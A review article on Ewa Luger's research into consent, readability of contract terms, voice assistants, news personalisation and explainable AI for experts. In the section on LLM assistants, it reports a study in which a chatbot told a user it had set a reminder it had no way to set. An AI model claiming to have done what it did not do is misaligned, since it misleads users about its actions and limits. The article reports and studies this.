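# Ewa Luger's research on explainable AI and human-AI interaction, and her work as co-director of BRAID

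## Ewa Luger's career and her early work on consent

Ewa Luger is Chair of Human-Data Interaction at the University of Edinburgh. Her field is human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computer systems and how best to design them. She studies what people understand about the data-driven systems they use, including artificial intelligence (AI), and what designers would have to change to help people understand more. She and the philosopher Shannon Vallor co-direct Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID), a UK research programme funded by the Arts and Humanities Research Council.

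Luger came to academic research late and from outside computing; her first two degrees are in politics and international relations. Edinburgh College of Art dates her work on digital exclusion at NIACE, a charity for adult learners, from 1999 to 2014, which overlaps with her doctorate. She recalled in Data-Driven Innovation's *Dr Ewa Luger*, an interview from her early years at Edinburgh, that many of the people she worked with struggled with basic computer skills and relied on someone else to complete essential tasks online. She had come to see that technology could exclude people as easily as help them.

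In 2009 she joined the first cohort of the Horizon doctoral training centre at the University of Nottingham. Her thesis, *Consent reconfigured*, dealt with ubiquitous computing, in which computers are built into ordinary surroundings. These computers, such as sensors and wearable devices, often have no screen to show a consent form. Researchers already knew that consent worked badly on websites. According to Horizon CDT's *Dr Ewa Luger (2009 cohort)*, she asked how far the same model could apply to systems that people barely notice.

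In September 2014 she joined Microsoft Research in Cambridge, where she also studied voice assistants. She moved to Edinburgh on a Chancellor's Fellowship in August 2016 but continued to work with Microsoft as a consultant ethicist until 2020. Horizon CDT's *Dr Ewa Luger* dates her doctorate to 2014 and her full professorship to 2022.

### What it means to understand a system

Human-data interaction, the subject of Luger's chair, is the study of how people understand, control and contest what others do with data about them. Richard Mortier, Hamed Haddadi, Tristan Henderson, Derek McAuley and Jon Crowcroft proposed it in the early 2010s, with three aims. Legibility means people can see that someone is processing their data and can make sense of it. Agency is the power to act on that knowledge, by refusing consent, correcting an error or reviewing what a company has inferred. Negotiability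 is the chance to revisit the arrangement when circumstances change, such as when a company rewrites its privacy policy or sells the data. *Beyond the EULA* (2017) applied these aims to data mining and found all three missing in ordinary practice, where ticking one box often counts as consent to every later use.

Explainable AI (XAI) is a narrower field, made up of methods meant to show people why an AI system produced a given output. Intelligibility, a term that recurs in Luger's work, is how well the people who use a system or are affected by it can understand what it does and why.

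Suppose an energy company uses a model to decide which customers must pay in advance. An XAI method might show that two late payments weighed most heavily in one customer's case. She may still not know that a model made the decision, that the company had bought her credit record, or how to challenge the result. She also has a mental model, her own idea of how the system works and what it can do. If she thinks a clerk reviewed her account, she will call and try to persuade the clerk, and a correct list of weighted inputs will not help her much. REPHRAIN, a UK research centre on privacy and online harm, lists how to make intelligent networked systems intelligible to their users among Luger's interests, and her first studies of this problem dealt with contracts.

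### Measuring the small print

In *Consent for All* (2013), a paper for CHI, the main conference in HCI, Luger and her Nottingham colleagues Stuart Moran and Tom Rodden examined the terms and conditions of major UK energy suppliers. Consent is especially difficult in this setting because a household can't decline electricity as easily as it can decline a social network. The researchers scored the documents' readability with SMOG, the "Simple Measure of Gobbledygook", according to the Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019). The terms were well beyond what a functionally literate adult, someone who reads well enough for everyday life, could be expected to understand.

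G. Harry McLaughlin published SMOG in 1969. The formula needs only two counts:

SMOG grade = 1.0430 × √(30 × P ÷ S) + 3.1291

P is the number of words with three or more syllables, counting repeats, and S is the number of sentences. The result estimates the US school grade a reader must have completed to understand the text. Here is an invented clause from an energy contract:

*The supplier may alter these conditions after written notification. Continued consumption of electricity constitutes acceptance of the amended conditions. You may leave if you pay what you owe.*

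The first sentence has three long words (supplier, conditions, notification), the second has seven and the third has none. Ten long words in three sentences is equivalent to 100 in thirty, and the square root of 100 is 10. The grade is therefore 10.43 + 3.13, or about 13.6, which is university level. A proper test uses thirty sentences, so this grade only illustrates the arithmetic.

The clause could be rewritten as *We can change these terms if we write to you first. If you keep using power after that, you accept the new terms. You may leave if you pay what you owe.* This version has no long words, so its grade falls to 3.1, the lowest the formula can give, but the supplier can still change the terms whenever it likes.

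The Nottingham team also built Literatin, a browser plug-in that scores a company's terms and compares them with well-known books. Mortier, then a lecturer at Nottingham, ran it on Google's November 2013 terms, and Quartz published the results in *Google's new terms of service are harder to read than Beowulf*. Literatin's scores seem to follow a British version of SMOG, which adds 8 to the square root to give a reading age in years. These scores are not comparable with US grades. The invented clause above, for example, scores 18 on the British scale. Working backwards from each score gives the density of long words it implies.

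| Text | Literatin score | Implied long words per 30 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's terms | 19.39 | about 130 |
| Google's terms | 15.48 | about 56 |
| Homer's *Iliad* | 15.3 | about 53 |
| *Beowulf* (presumably in translation) | 13.9 | about 35 |
| Level that Luger suggested | 12 | 16 |

By Literatin's estimate, 43% of adults in England could not read Google's terms. Luger said in the same article, which Quartz republished from the academic news site The Conversation, that a score of about 12 would make the terms readable to around 85%. Google's lawyers would have had to cut roughly 70% of the long words to reach that score.

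SMOG is a crude measure. The word "electricity" raises a text's score even though it is familiar, while "lien" and "waive" do not. Although a high score is good evidence that many people will struggle with a text, researchers still have to question readers directly to find out whether they have understood a text with a low score.

### Agreement, understanding and choice

Luger argues throughout her consent papers that a customer's agreement can prove acceptance of a company's terms only if the customer was in a position to know what those terms were. Companies rely on agreement as proof, but when much of the public can't understand the wording, a click on "I agree" shows little more than that someone wanted the service.

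A later randomised experiment, *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026), supports the last step. Participants took a quiz on a privacy policy, and in three of the six conditions they could agree to the policy whatever they scored. In those three conditions, 96.9% of participants who reached the pass mark agreed, as did 97.3% of those who fell short. Whether someone agreed was therefore almost no guide to whether they had understood the policy. However, the experiment did not assign understanding at random, and because nearly everyone agreed, there was little room for a difference to appear.

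The same figures suggest that clearer wording may not change what people do, since participants who understood the policy went ahead as readily as the rest. Even plainly written policies take time to read. The Behavioural Insights Team cites a 2008 estimate by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor that reading every privacy policy a person encounters would take about 200 hours a year, and notes the OECD's view that skipping them is a reasonable response.

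A more basic objection is that simpler wording does not give people a real choice. A customer who understands every word of the rewritten energy clause has no more power over the supplier than before. Standard contracts are not negotiable, as The Conversation's *Research shows most online consumer contracts are incomprehensible but still legally binding* points out, and the law holds consumers to them whether or not they have read them. Corren (2023) argues in *The Consent Burden in Consumer and Digital Markets* that consent shifts the work of gathering information, and eventually the liability for a bad outcome, from firms to individuals under the guise of giving them control. If she is right, a readable contract could make matters worse by strengthening the firm's claim that the customer knew what they were agreeing to.

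Luger's collaborators saw much of this at the time. In the article on Google's terms that Quartz republished, Mortier complained that users were "either in or out", and wanted graduated forms of agreement and a workable way to withdraw. In *An emerging tool kit for attaining informed consent in UbiComp*, Moran, Luger and Rodden (2014) called existing methods of obtaining consent outdated for ubiquitous computing and discussed several new ones. In the terms of human-data interaction, readable wording improves legibility but not agency or negotiability. It still helps, because a household that cannot do without electricity is better off knowing that the price may rise. But agency and negotiability have to come from the people who build the system, and Luger studied those people next.

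### Data protection law as a deck of cards

By 2015 the European Union was drafting the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which would require organisations to build data protection into their systems from the start. In *Playing the Legal Card*, Luger, Urquhart and colleagues (2015) asked how and when to involve designers in that work. They chose ideation cards, a familiar design tool. A team draws prompts from a deck and has to work them into its plans.

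They first surveyed seven UK legal academics about four parts of the draft law: notifying people of data breaches, explicit consent, the right to have data erased, and privacy by design. Several doubted the legal idea of consent itself. "It is not informed consent to tick a box on a webpage", one wrote. Another comment was that the problem was often people's lack of control over data collection, which is close to the objection about choice.

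The answers shaped five "regulation" cards. Thirty more cards described ten systems to design, ten groups of users and ten practical constraints, such as low cost. One of the systems was a location tracker that would let parents and teachers follow truants.

Twenty-one designers took part, in four workshops. Most were HCI specialists or systems architects, with between one and sixteen years of experience. Their knowledge of data protection law was thin:

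- Eleven had received basic awareness training at school, at university or at work.
- Three knew of the law only through the media, and two had only a passing awareness of it.
- Four had picked up a working knowledge on the job, and one was a privacy specialist.

Each group had thirty minutes to design a system. At five-minute intervals, the group turned over the system card, the user card, the constraints and finally the regulation cards. Because the regulation cards came last, the researchers could see whether a group had thought about data protection without a prompt.

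Three groups had done so from the first card. The exception was a group of mostly systems architects, who had drawn a car that takes over from bad drivers, with ex-offenders and people on probation as its users. They did decide early to store data locally, but their reason was to avoid legal trouble if the police asked for it. When they got the card for explicit consent, they proposed projecting the information onto the windscreen and treating starting the engine as agreement. One of them then said, "We've just designed the Ubicomp equivalent of terms and conditions haven't we?"

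A group with more HCI experience had to design a wearable health monitor for "everyone", which its members at first thought impossible. They came up with a charm bracelet on which each bead stood for a type of data. The wearer clipped a bead on to consent to sharing that data and took it off to withdraw consent. The bracelet was only a sketch, but it makes consent partial and reversible, which rewording a contract cannot do.

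Across the workshops, Luger and colleagues found that designers wanted to protect users but seldom connected this with the law, which they saw as a compliance matter for someone else. They also thought that explicit consent would spoil a system meant to be unobtrusive. Some of their assumptions about users were crude. One group assumed that people over 65 would be frail and easily confused, and the architects assumed that the ex-offenders would reoffend. Breach notification surprised some participants, and one called having to design for it "quite scary". When the groups ranked their cards by importance, regulation came just behind the system and the user, but most participants felt ill-equipped to act as regulators themselves.

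The exercise shows that a deck of cards can start a conversation about law early in a design, and that all the participants felt they had learned something. It had no comparison group or follow-up, so it doesn't show whether anyone went on to build a better product. The ranking also came right after a half-hour session that had ended on the law. Each group drew different cards, so the architects' indifference may be partly due to the car and the ex-offenders on theirs. The architects were the least convinced by the format and wanted far more detail than a card could hold, which is a real weakness because the regulation cards had the most effect on their group.

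Later projects reused the study's method. Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Privacy by Design Cards* describes a later set for the GDPR, which its makers tried out in universities, multinational companies, small firms and public bodies. Urquhart, Lechelt and colleagues (2024), in *The Right to Repair (R2R) cards*, applied the idea to a different area of law. Lachlan Urquhart, a co-author of the 2015 paper, led the project, with Luger and Melissa Terras as co-investigators. According to Design Informatics' *Right to Repair Cards*, the cards are meant to help designers of internet-connected consumer devices make products that last longer, as many such devices become useless early through planned obsolescence.

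## What ordinary users understand of voice assistants and personalised news

In her research on voice assistants at Microsoft, Luger talked to real users, whereas the designers in the card workshops had to imagine theirs. Siri, Google Now and similar products are conversational agents, software that carries out tasks in response to spoken or typed language. Apple launched Siri in 2011, but four years later HCI researchers still knew little about how people used such products in daily life. For *Like Having a Really bad PA* (2016), Luger and her Microsoft Research colleague Abigail Sellen asked 14 regular users what kept them talking to their phones and what put them off.

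Luger and Sellen interviewed nine men and five women, aged 25 to 60, by telephone or Skype between November 2014 and February 2015. The participants, twelve of them British, had answered an open call on email and social media. Ten used Siri, five used Google Now and one used Microsoft's Cortana; two of them used both Siri and Google Now. In interviews lasting between 20 and 49 minutes, Luger and Sellen asked participants to describe a task step by step. They then grouped individual statements from the transcripts into broader themes, and kept recruiting people until the interviews produced nothing new.

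Most participants wanted an assistant for moments when their hands were busy, such as while cycling, driving or looking after children. They mainly asked about the weather and set reminders. Many began with ordinary speech, such as asking whether to take an umbrella, and then cut the request down until it worked. They dropped words, slowed down, exaggerated their pronunciation and even changed their accents.

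### Norman's two gulfs

Luger and Sellen explained these difficulties with two terms from the design researcher Donald Norman. The gulf of execution is the gap between what a user wants to do and the actions a system allows. The gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of telling from a system's behaviour what state it is in and what it has done.

A participant called Allan ran into both gulfs when he asked Siri about the day's weather and then about tomorrow's. Siri offered to search the web for "what about tomorrow". It treated each request separately, so he would presumably have had to ask a complete new question, but nothing on the phone showed him this (the gulf of execution). The offer of a web search also didn't show him what had gone wrong (the gulf of evaluation). Siri might have misheard him, lost track of the subject or had no forecast for the next day, and each fault would need a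 different second attempt. Allan was one of the four most technically knowledgeable people in the study.

Half of the participants said they did not know what their assistant could do. Most were unsure whether it learned from them, so they could not tell whether they were training it or it was training them. When an assistant failed at a key task, people typically gave up on that task after two to six attempts. Sarah, a magazine editor, remembered thinking, "No, you're always going to be rubbish". Many then used the assistant only for basic jobs such as reminders.

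People with less technical knowledge expected more at the start and tended to blame themselves when a request failed. Some said it made them feel stupid. Rob, a data analyst, was more forgiving because he knew voice recognition was hard.

All but one of the participants had started by playing with the assistant, often by looking for jokes its makers had scripted as replies to certain phrases. Denise, who could not get Siri to follow her requests, said "she nailed the jokes though". Scripted jokes require no understanding of the conversation, but in people, wit is a sign of intelligence. Luger and Sellen argue that the jokes led users to expect a cleverness that the rest of the system lacked. Sarah was sure that Siri had once answered her sarcasm with sarcasm.

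Everyone wanted to check the results of complex tasks on the screen, which defeated the main purpose of a hands-free tool. Even the two most committed users would not send a message without reading it first, and several people refused to let an assistant place a call in case it rang the wrong person.

Luger and Sellen made four recommendations:

- Design the assistant to reveal how intelligent it is, so that users don't fall back on their experience of talking to people.
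- Reconsider what jokes promise, and look for playful exchanges that help users judge the system's abilities.
- Convey abilities and limits during ordinary use. At the time, users mostly learned about a limit by running into it.
- Rethink feedback for people whose eyes and hands are busy. A page of search results is little help to a cyclist.

They offered these as directions for future work and did not build or test a new design.

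### How much 14 interviews can show

"Half" means seven people, and the figure of two to six failures comes from participants' memory, not from usage logs. The recruitment call asked for regular users, so it missed most people who had abandoned their assistants altogether, and the study probably understates how readily people gave up. It also found that people who put more work into learning their assistant were more satisfied, but they may have been willing to do more work because they were already satisfied.

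Two of Luger and Sellen's comparisons are shaky. They reported no meaningful differences between men and women, yet four of the five women said their assistant could not reliably recognise their voices, a problem that was less consistent among the men. They also wrote that Google Now users, who treated the product as a search tool, had more accurate expectations than Siri users, and they used this as part of their argument against jokes in assistants. Only three participants used Google Now alone. Dan said he felt lost because he had no idea what it could do. Emily said it had never met her expectations, even after she lowered them. Rob had modest expectations, but his technical knowledge could explain them.

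The University of Edinburgh submitted *Like having a really bad PA* to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, the UK's national assessment of university research. *Let Them Down Easy!*, a 2025 study of how people react to chatbot guardrails, cites the paper. Assistants built on large language models (LLMs), which generate text from patterns learned in training, have since replaced the products Luger and Sellen studied, so research on these newer assistants is a better test of the findings than citations are.

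### When failures stop being visible

The gulf of execution is narrower than it was for Allan, because a user can now ask ChatGPT a follow-up question in everyday language and usually get a relevant reply. But many people still don't know what their assistant can do. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) screened 11,429 conversations about Python programming from a free chatbot. They found 450 in which someone asked for something the chatbot had no way to do. In 221 of these, the user expected it to read a web page or other online source.

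The chatbot's replies often obscured the problem, and only 30.7% of the 450 conversations contained an explicit refusal. When one user asked for a reminder to phone someone in two days, the chatbot replied that it had set one, although it had no calendar and could not send reminders. Siri's web searches, by contrast, had at least made it clear that something had gone wrong. The refusal rate was 62.9% for images, which are hard to fake in text, and 25.3% for online material. None of the users who asked for an image did so again in another conversation, while 18% of those who expected internet access repeated the mistake. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, however, that people who met a clear refusal may have stopped using the chatbot.

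The conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and involve GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without extra tools. Many assistants can now browse the web and run code, so these particular mistakes matter less. The 450 conversations are only about 4% of those screened, but a mistaken belief can show up in a log only if the user acts on it.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how people respond to an AI assistant when they cannot see its failures. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an LLM and could change their answers. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong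 one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the always-right model 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48% of the time.

This result helps to explain the 2016 findings. Siri's users could see immediately whether an alarm had appeared on the screen, and they lowered their expectations within a few attempts. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medical symptom may never find out whether the answer was right. The experiment was a hard test because participants had little knowledge to check the model against. A separate group of students got only 47% of the questions right when choosing between two options. In another of the experiments, participants followed LLM advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

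The answers themselves can add to the misplaced trust. The models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time. People generally overestimate the accuracy of LLM answers, according to UC Irvine's 2025 summary of *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that in the same group's experiments with 301 participants, longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

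The usual error has therefore shifted towards too much trust, at least where people can't check the answer. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. People also still make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine's advice even though it is better than human judgement. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites evidence that some users hesitate to accept predictions from models that are far more accurate than people. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* also describes a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to discount AI advice they should have taken.

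Technical knowledge still affects how users interpret a nonsensical answer. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarises research showing that experienced users treat such an answer as an error and carry on, while novices think the model is acting on its own and find it uncanny. The argument about jokes also has some experimental support. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) compared videos that presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions, and found that the companion framing changed which mental abilities people thought the models had. The study did not test jokes, but it shows that a friendly presentation can change what people believe about a system.

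The recommendation to convey limits before a failure has held up best. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), people who had used chatbots for mental health support and mental health professionals wanted the limits explained before a chatbot first refused to help. Luger and Sellen wanted the assistant to convey its abilities through the interaction, but a chatbot that invents a reminder is an unreliable source of information about what it can do. O'Brien and colleagues instead recommend giving this information outside the conversation.

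### Control over personalised news

Users of a news app that chooses stories for each reader have even less evidence of how it works, because they never see the stories it left out. In Luger's consent research, people agreed to terms they had no power to change. That research left open whether people would use such power if they had it, and personalised news raises the same question.

*Agency Aspirations* (Rezk, Simkute and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of young adults in the UK by a team that included Luger and two BBC researchers. In earlier surveys and interviews with 211 people aged 16 to 34, the team had found a wish for more control, more transparency and less data collection, without any loss in the quality of recommendations. To see whether people would act on that wish, the team built NAIRS, a fictional news recommender. NAIRS was a "provotype", a prototype meant to provoke reactions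 rather than become a product.

NAIRS asked some questions about news habits, showed between six and 18 stories and gave each user one of 16 "News Personality Types". Each type combined four traits, which NAIRS worked out partly from behaviour:

| Trait | Behaviour that NAIRS counted |
|---|---|
| Proactive or receptive | Clicking "like", "dislike" or "skip" was proactive; clicking "next" was receptive |
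| Variety or loyalty | Liking stories from several news outlets, or staying on them for over five seconds, suggested variety |
| Exploration or familiarity | The same signals, applied to topics such as sport and politics |
| Attentive or distracted | Staying more than 15 seconds beyond the expected reading time was distracted |

Sixteen people took part in June and July 2023. After the first round, they saw their type and a matching news feed, and could switch to another type. In the second round, NAIRS overrode the type if the person's behaviour no longer fitted it. Half of the participants were told that an algorithm had done this, and the other half were told that an editor's rules had done it, though the calculation was the same for both groups.

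Most participants liked having the choice, but only seven changed their type. Some of the others agreed with their label. One did not want to give the system more information, and another worried about spoiling the rest of the session. Several people saw control as extra work. One of them said, "It's just not something that I have time for", but had changed type anyway. Two others who had reservations about having control had also changed theirs. Rezk and colleagues conclude that a gap between intention and behaviour is too simple an explanation. Keeping an accurate label is also a choice, and some participants felt in control because they could stop using the system.

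The second round is more troubling. NAIRS overrode every participant's type, and the researchers concede that the rule may have been too strict. All nine people who had kept their original type went from "exploration" to "familiarity", which looks more like an effect of the scoring than nine changes of taste within an hour or so. Yet participants mostly found reasons to accept the new type, such as having varied interests or the system having learned more about them. "I think now this is like my real self", said one. They were much quicker to object to the news feed, where they could easily spot an unwanted sports story. They had little way to check an abstract label, and many trusted it over their own view of themselves.

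NAIRS showed people that it had changed their type but not why. Some were satisfied with that, while others wanted a reason. One participant suggested a message like "in the last two articles you did this, that's why we changed this". This kind of explanation would narrow the gulf of evaluation and give users something specific to dispute.

The sample was small and recruited through university mailing lists and flyers. Participants also had little reason to adjust an unfamiliar system they used for only one session. They might make more changes to a feed they used every day, or they might lose interest after a few days, as one participant predicted. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, point to a risk in leaving the choice to the algorithm, because social media feeds infer preferences from past behaviour,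 and what holds people's attention often differs from what they value.

A fuller report on the 211 people, *User-centric tensions* (2024), adds that they thought the benefits of personalised media outweighed the harms, but had mixed feelings about how comfortable they were with it. Their age may partly explain why they saw more benefit than harm. In a survey reported in the Reuters Institute's *How audiences think about news personalisation*, 54% of under-35s were comfortable with automated selection on social media, compared with 38% of older people. *Opportunity structures for user acceptance of news recommender systems*, which compared several countries, however, found that concerns about news recommenders outweighed the perceived benefits.

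Rezk and colleagues recommend offering controls even if few people use them, and showing users which of their actions led to which recommendations. They also suggest that a news service should detect harmful habits, such as compulsively reading bad news, and steer people away from them, giving the details only to users who look for them. This could help readers who have no time to manage a feed, but the service would also be making another decision about them that many would never notice.

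## Explaining AI to scientists, journalists and other experts

Journalists, doctors and scientists often have to use decision-support systems, which give them a recommendation or analysis but leave them to make the decision and answer for the result. Luger studied this group with Auste Simkute, a doctoral student at Edinburgh whom she supervised with Michael Evans and Rhianne Jones of the BBC.

Experts, like ordinary users, can trust a machine's advice too much (automation bias) or too little (algorithm aversion). Developers of explainable AI hope to prevent both errors by helping experts tell good advice from bad. In her doctoral thesis, *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, Simkute (2024) argues that explanations have rarely helped experts do this.

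### Why explanations fail experts

SHAP, which Simkute describes as the most popular technique for explaining individual outputs, uses game theory to divide the credit for an output among the inputs. It starts from the model's average output and gives each input a share of the difference. Suppose a tool that matches photographs to news stories gives pictures an average score of 0.40, and gives one picture 0.91. A SHAP explanation might attribute 0.30 of the difference to the caption, 0.16 to the faces and 0.05 to the picture quality:

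0.40 + 0.30 + 0.16 + 0.05 = 0.91

From these invented numbers a picture editor learns that the caption mattered most, but not whether the caption is right.

Experts also reason differently. In the psychologist Gary Klein's account, an experienced person notices cues, matches them to past cases and acts on the first option that fits, usually without comparing alternatives. A summary can remove the details that experts use as cues. Simkute cites expert weather forecasters who refused to use a computer's metrics because these were "too smooth", showing the main trends without the noise.

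Explanations also add work. The expert already has to judge the case and the machine's output, and now has to interpret a chart that may require training in statistics. If explanations appear every time and seldom matter, people learn to click past them.

An explanation that people read may encourage automation bias, because it can make a system look fairer or more transparent than it is. The length of an explanation alone can add to readers' misplaced confidence, as it did with chatbot answers.

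Algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, calls for a different remedy. Simkute cites research by Berkeley Dietvorst in which people were more willing to rely on an algorithm when they could adjust its output, even slightly. But greater reliance is an improvement only when the system is right, so reducing aversion can increase automation bias.

### Expertise, risk and time pressure

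Simkute, Luger, Bronwyn Jones, Evans and Rhianne Jones set out a framework for choosing explanations in *Explainability for experts* (2021). They argued that existing explanations were mostly ineffective in decision-making and could lead to a loss of human expertise, according to *New Publication about Making Algorithms More Explainable*, a notice from PETRAS, a UK research centre on the security of internet-connected devices. Simkute did the research and wrote the paper, apart from a journalism case study that she prepared with Bronwyn Jones, an experienced journalist. Chapter 5 of Simkute's thesis gives a fuller version.

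A designer begins with three questions about the person who will use the system, and answers each with "high" or "low":

- Expertise: how much experience does this person have of making the decision without AI? Skill with AI does not count.
- Risk: how much harm would a mistake do, how many people would it affect, and could anyone reverse it?
- Time pressure: how much does a delay cost?

Expertise matters because experts and novices use information differently. Simkute cites a 1992 study in which experienced nurses could anticipate illness, while novices working from a checklist could only diagnose it. When the risk is high, there is reason to slow experts down, because they can be overconfident in their intuition. People under time pressure can take in less information and, when they see several options, tend to stop at the first acceptable one.

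The answers produce eight situations, each with its own kind of explanation.

| Person and risk | With time to spare | Under time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, high risk | A warning about the risk, an extra step to open the explanation, and tools for changing inputs and exploring the raw data | The same aims, with one item at a time, less on the screen and the critical features marked |
| Expert, low risk | Colours and symbols that fit into the normal workflow, with optional tools for exploring | One item at a time, with checklists |
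| Novice, high risk | A warning about the risk, a checklist and detailed descriptions for comparing every option | A shorter explanation that highlights critical information and shows where to look next |
| Novice, low risk | Detailed descriptions, with the chance to question the output and give feedback | Features in order of importance, with a path to follow |

Most of this advice comes from decades of research on how experts make decisions and work with automation in fields such as air traffic control, weather forecasting and medicine. Simkute assumes that the findings also apply to AI. She warns that an interface built around experts' habits could preserve their biases.

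### An image tool in an invented newsroom

To show the framework in use, Simkute and Bronwyn Jones imagined a designer called Leila, who has to add explanations to a tool that uses facial recognition and image quality to suggest pictures for news stories. Leila watches Ada, an experienced journalist with minutes to publish a story about Boris Johnson, Joe Biden and Cyril Ramaphosa at a G7 summit. Ada is unsure what Ramaphosa looks like and chooses the top-rated picture. She has never used such a tool before, so she asks a colleague and searches for other photographs, and finds that the third man in the picture is not Ramaphosa.

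Leila rates expertise, risk and time pressure as high, and the framework gives her six goals. She designs an interface that shows one piece of information at a time, hides detail until Ada asks for it, marks the critical features and signals the risk. The goals include both slowing Ada down and helping her recognise critical information quickly, but nothing in Leila's design slows Ada down. Simkute later recommends compulsory checks even for people in a hurry, though a newsroom would still have to decide how much delay it could accept.

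Ada's expertise is also hard to rate as high or low. She knows how to choose a news picture, but she doesn't know Ramaphosa's face. Since she caught the mistake by comparing pictures, a labelled portrait might have helped her more than any explanation of how the tool scored the image.

Leila then watches Marc, a novice with no strict deadline, who is putting together a gallery from the Cannes Film Festival. She rates the risk as low and plans detailed descriptions of the features behind each suggestion. The next day a colleague sends Marc a blog post accusing their employer of erasing black and minority ethnic winners, and he realises that the tool had recommended only white celebrities. The risk was higher than Leila thought, and explanations of individual pictures would have been unlikely to expose a bias that shows up only across the whole selection.

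An expert in newsroom technology and several experienced BBC journalists checked that the scenarios were plausible. Simkute had planned to spend six months at the BBC observing real decisions, but the pandemic sent staff home, and busy journalists declined or cancelled her interviews. The BBC's AI tools for journalists were also still prototypes.

She held online workshops instead, with 32 BBC interface designers and seven design students. Most participants found two of the framework's goals too similar, so she merged them. Participants turned the goals for experts in high-risk situations into features such as traffic-light colours, a checklist to complete before deciding, and a way to bring in a second expert. One suggestion was to present 94% confidence as "right 19 times out of 20". That would mislead people if the tool were overconfident, like the language models in the previous section.

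The workshops show that designers can use the framework to generate ideas, but not that the ideas improve experts' decisions. To test that, researchers would have to give journalists a tool that is sometimes wrong and compare how often the journalists catch its mistakes with and without the new explanations.

### Explanations that teach

In *XAI for learning* (2022), the basis for chapter 6 of the thesis, Simkute and her co-authors proposed that explanations could also help people learn. An expert who mostly approves a machine's suggestions gets less practice, and a novice may never develop the skill at all. Simkute also sees a gap opening between "old" experts, who know their field but not AI, and "new" ones, who have technical skills but little experience in the field. She suggests that explanations could teach each group what it lacks.

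She borrows several techniques from psychology. Medical students who learned diseases by contrasting them, for instance, made better diagnoses than students who learned each one separately. A skin cancer tool could likewise explain its result by showing how a suspicious mole differs from the harmless kind it most resembles.

Cognitive forcing, a more intrusive technique, makes people stop and think before they settle on an answer. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, participants had to click to see an explanation, wait for it, or make a decision first and update it afterwards. These designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants disliked them.

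Simkute would therefore save demanding explanations for high-stakes, unfamiliar or rare cases, and for novices who want to learn. She would leave them out of routine or urgent decisions, and make them less demanding as a person's knowledge grows. She based the proposal on a review of earlier research and did not test whether experts learn more this way.

### What BBC journalists knew about AI

Designs like these assume that experts have a rough idea of what the AI in their work is doing. In *AI 'Everywhere and Nowhere'*, Jones, Jones and Luger (2022) found that journalists at the BBC often lacked this understanding. They analysed documents and interviewed 14 journalists to learn where the BBC used AI in news production and how journalists made sense of it. AI was spreading, but journalists relied on guesswork and imagination to explain it.

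Like Siri's users, journalists guess at how AI systems work, but their wrong guesses can affect what the public reads. Jones and colleagues warn that journalists who misunderstand these systems may be unable to question their outputs or influence how the newsroom uses them. They may also report badly on AI's effects on society.

The researchers recommend that public service broadcasters build knowledge of AI among individual staff, across the organisation and in the wider community. They treat the problem as social and cultural as well as technical, which makes sense because a better interface is little help to a journalist who doesn't know which of her tools use AI.

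The study was part of Intelligible Cloud and Edge AI (ICE-AI), a project with the BBC that ran from September 2019 to May 2022 and also produced the 2021 framework. In a poster about the work, *Intelligible Cloud & Edge AI (ICE-AI) Catalyser Project*, Luger and Jones called intelligibility a primary barrier to adopting AI in news and judged institutional readiness to be low. They suggested workshops where people from different disciplines try out prototypes and consider the possible consequences. The interviews took place before ChatGPT was released, so they are a poor guide to what journalists know now.

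### Scientists who could not start the software

Some experts run into problems with AI before an explanation could help them. *It is there, and you need it* (Simkute, Luger and colleagues, 2024) reports on a study of a research centre where scientists had more data than they could process by hand, but made little use of the AI software an in-house team had developed. Simkute spent four days in an open-plan office with both groups. She interviewed five people on the development side, including the AI team lead and the science director, and five scientists at various stages of a PhD. She also asked the scientists to show her how they used the software.

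The developers expected users to know the command line, where a person types instructions instead of clicking icons. Every scientist Simkute observed struggled with it, and one called installation "absolute hell". The developers thought their documentation was good, but one scientist could not find the necessary information in the printed guide.

They also assumed that anyone who needed help would ask. But the scientists were embarrassed to admit they could not do something so basic, and they tried colleagues and online videos first. One had a large amount of data but had not been able to extract anything from it. The developers also complained that they had to learn biology while nobody expected the scientists to learn computing.

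Two of the scientists worked with the AI team as part of their projects and were more positive than the others. One recalled that weekly meetings made little progress for about three months, until the chemists and developers understood each other. After that, this scientist felt free to ask basic questions. The other tested unfinished versions and suggested improvements.

Simkute and colleagues make three recommendations:

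- Help people actively when they start using a system, including with installation.
- Show them what it can do for their own work. Scientists who had ignored one program became interested when the developers ran it on data they were working with.
- Plan the collaboration in advance, with an agreed schedule and goals for each stage.

Simkute also reports in her thesis that, when she asked about explanations, the scientists said they did not know about a slider the AI team had built. The slider could show only the results the software was, for example, 90% certain of. The team lead found that the training booklet did not mention it, and another developer could not get it to work. Simkute concludes that basic support has to come first, because people who cannot run a program have no use for an explanation of its results.

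The order may be less strict than that. One scientist praised software whose traffic-light display turned yellow when something was wrong and gave the reason. Such a display is also an explanation, and it narrows the gulf of evaluation at the stage when new users need support.

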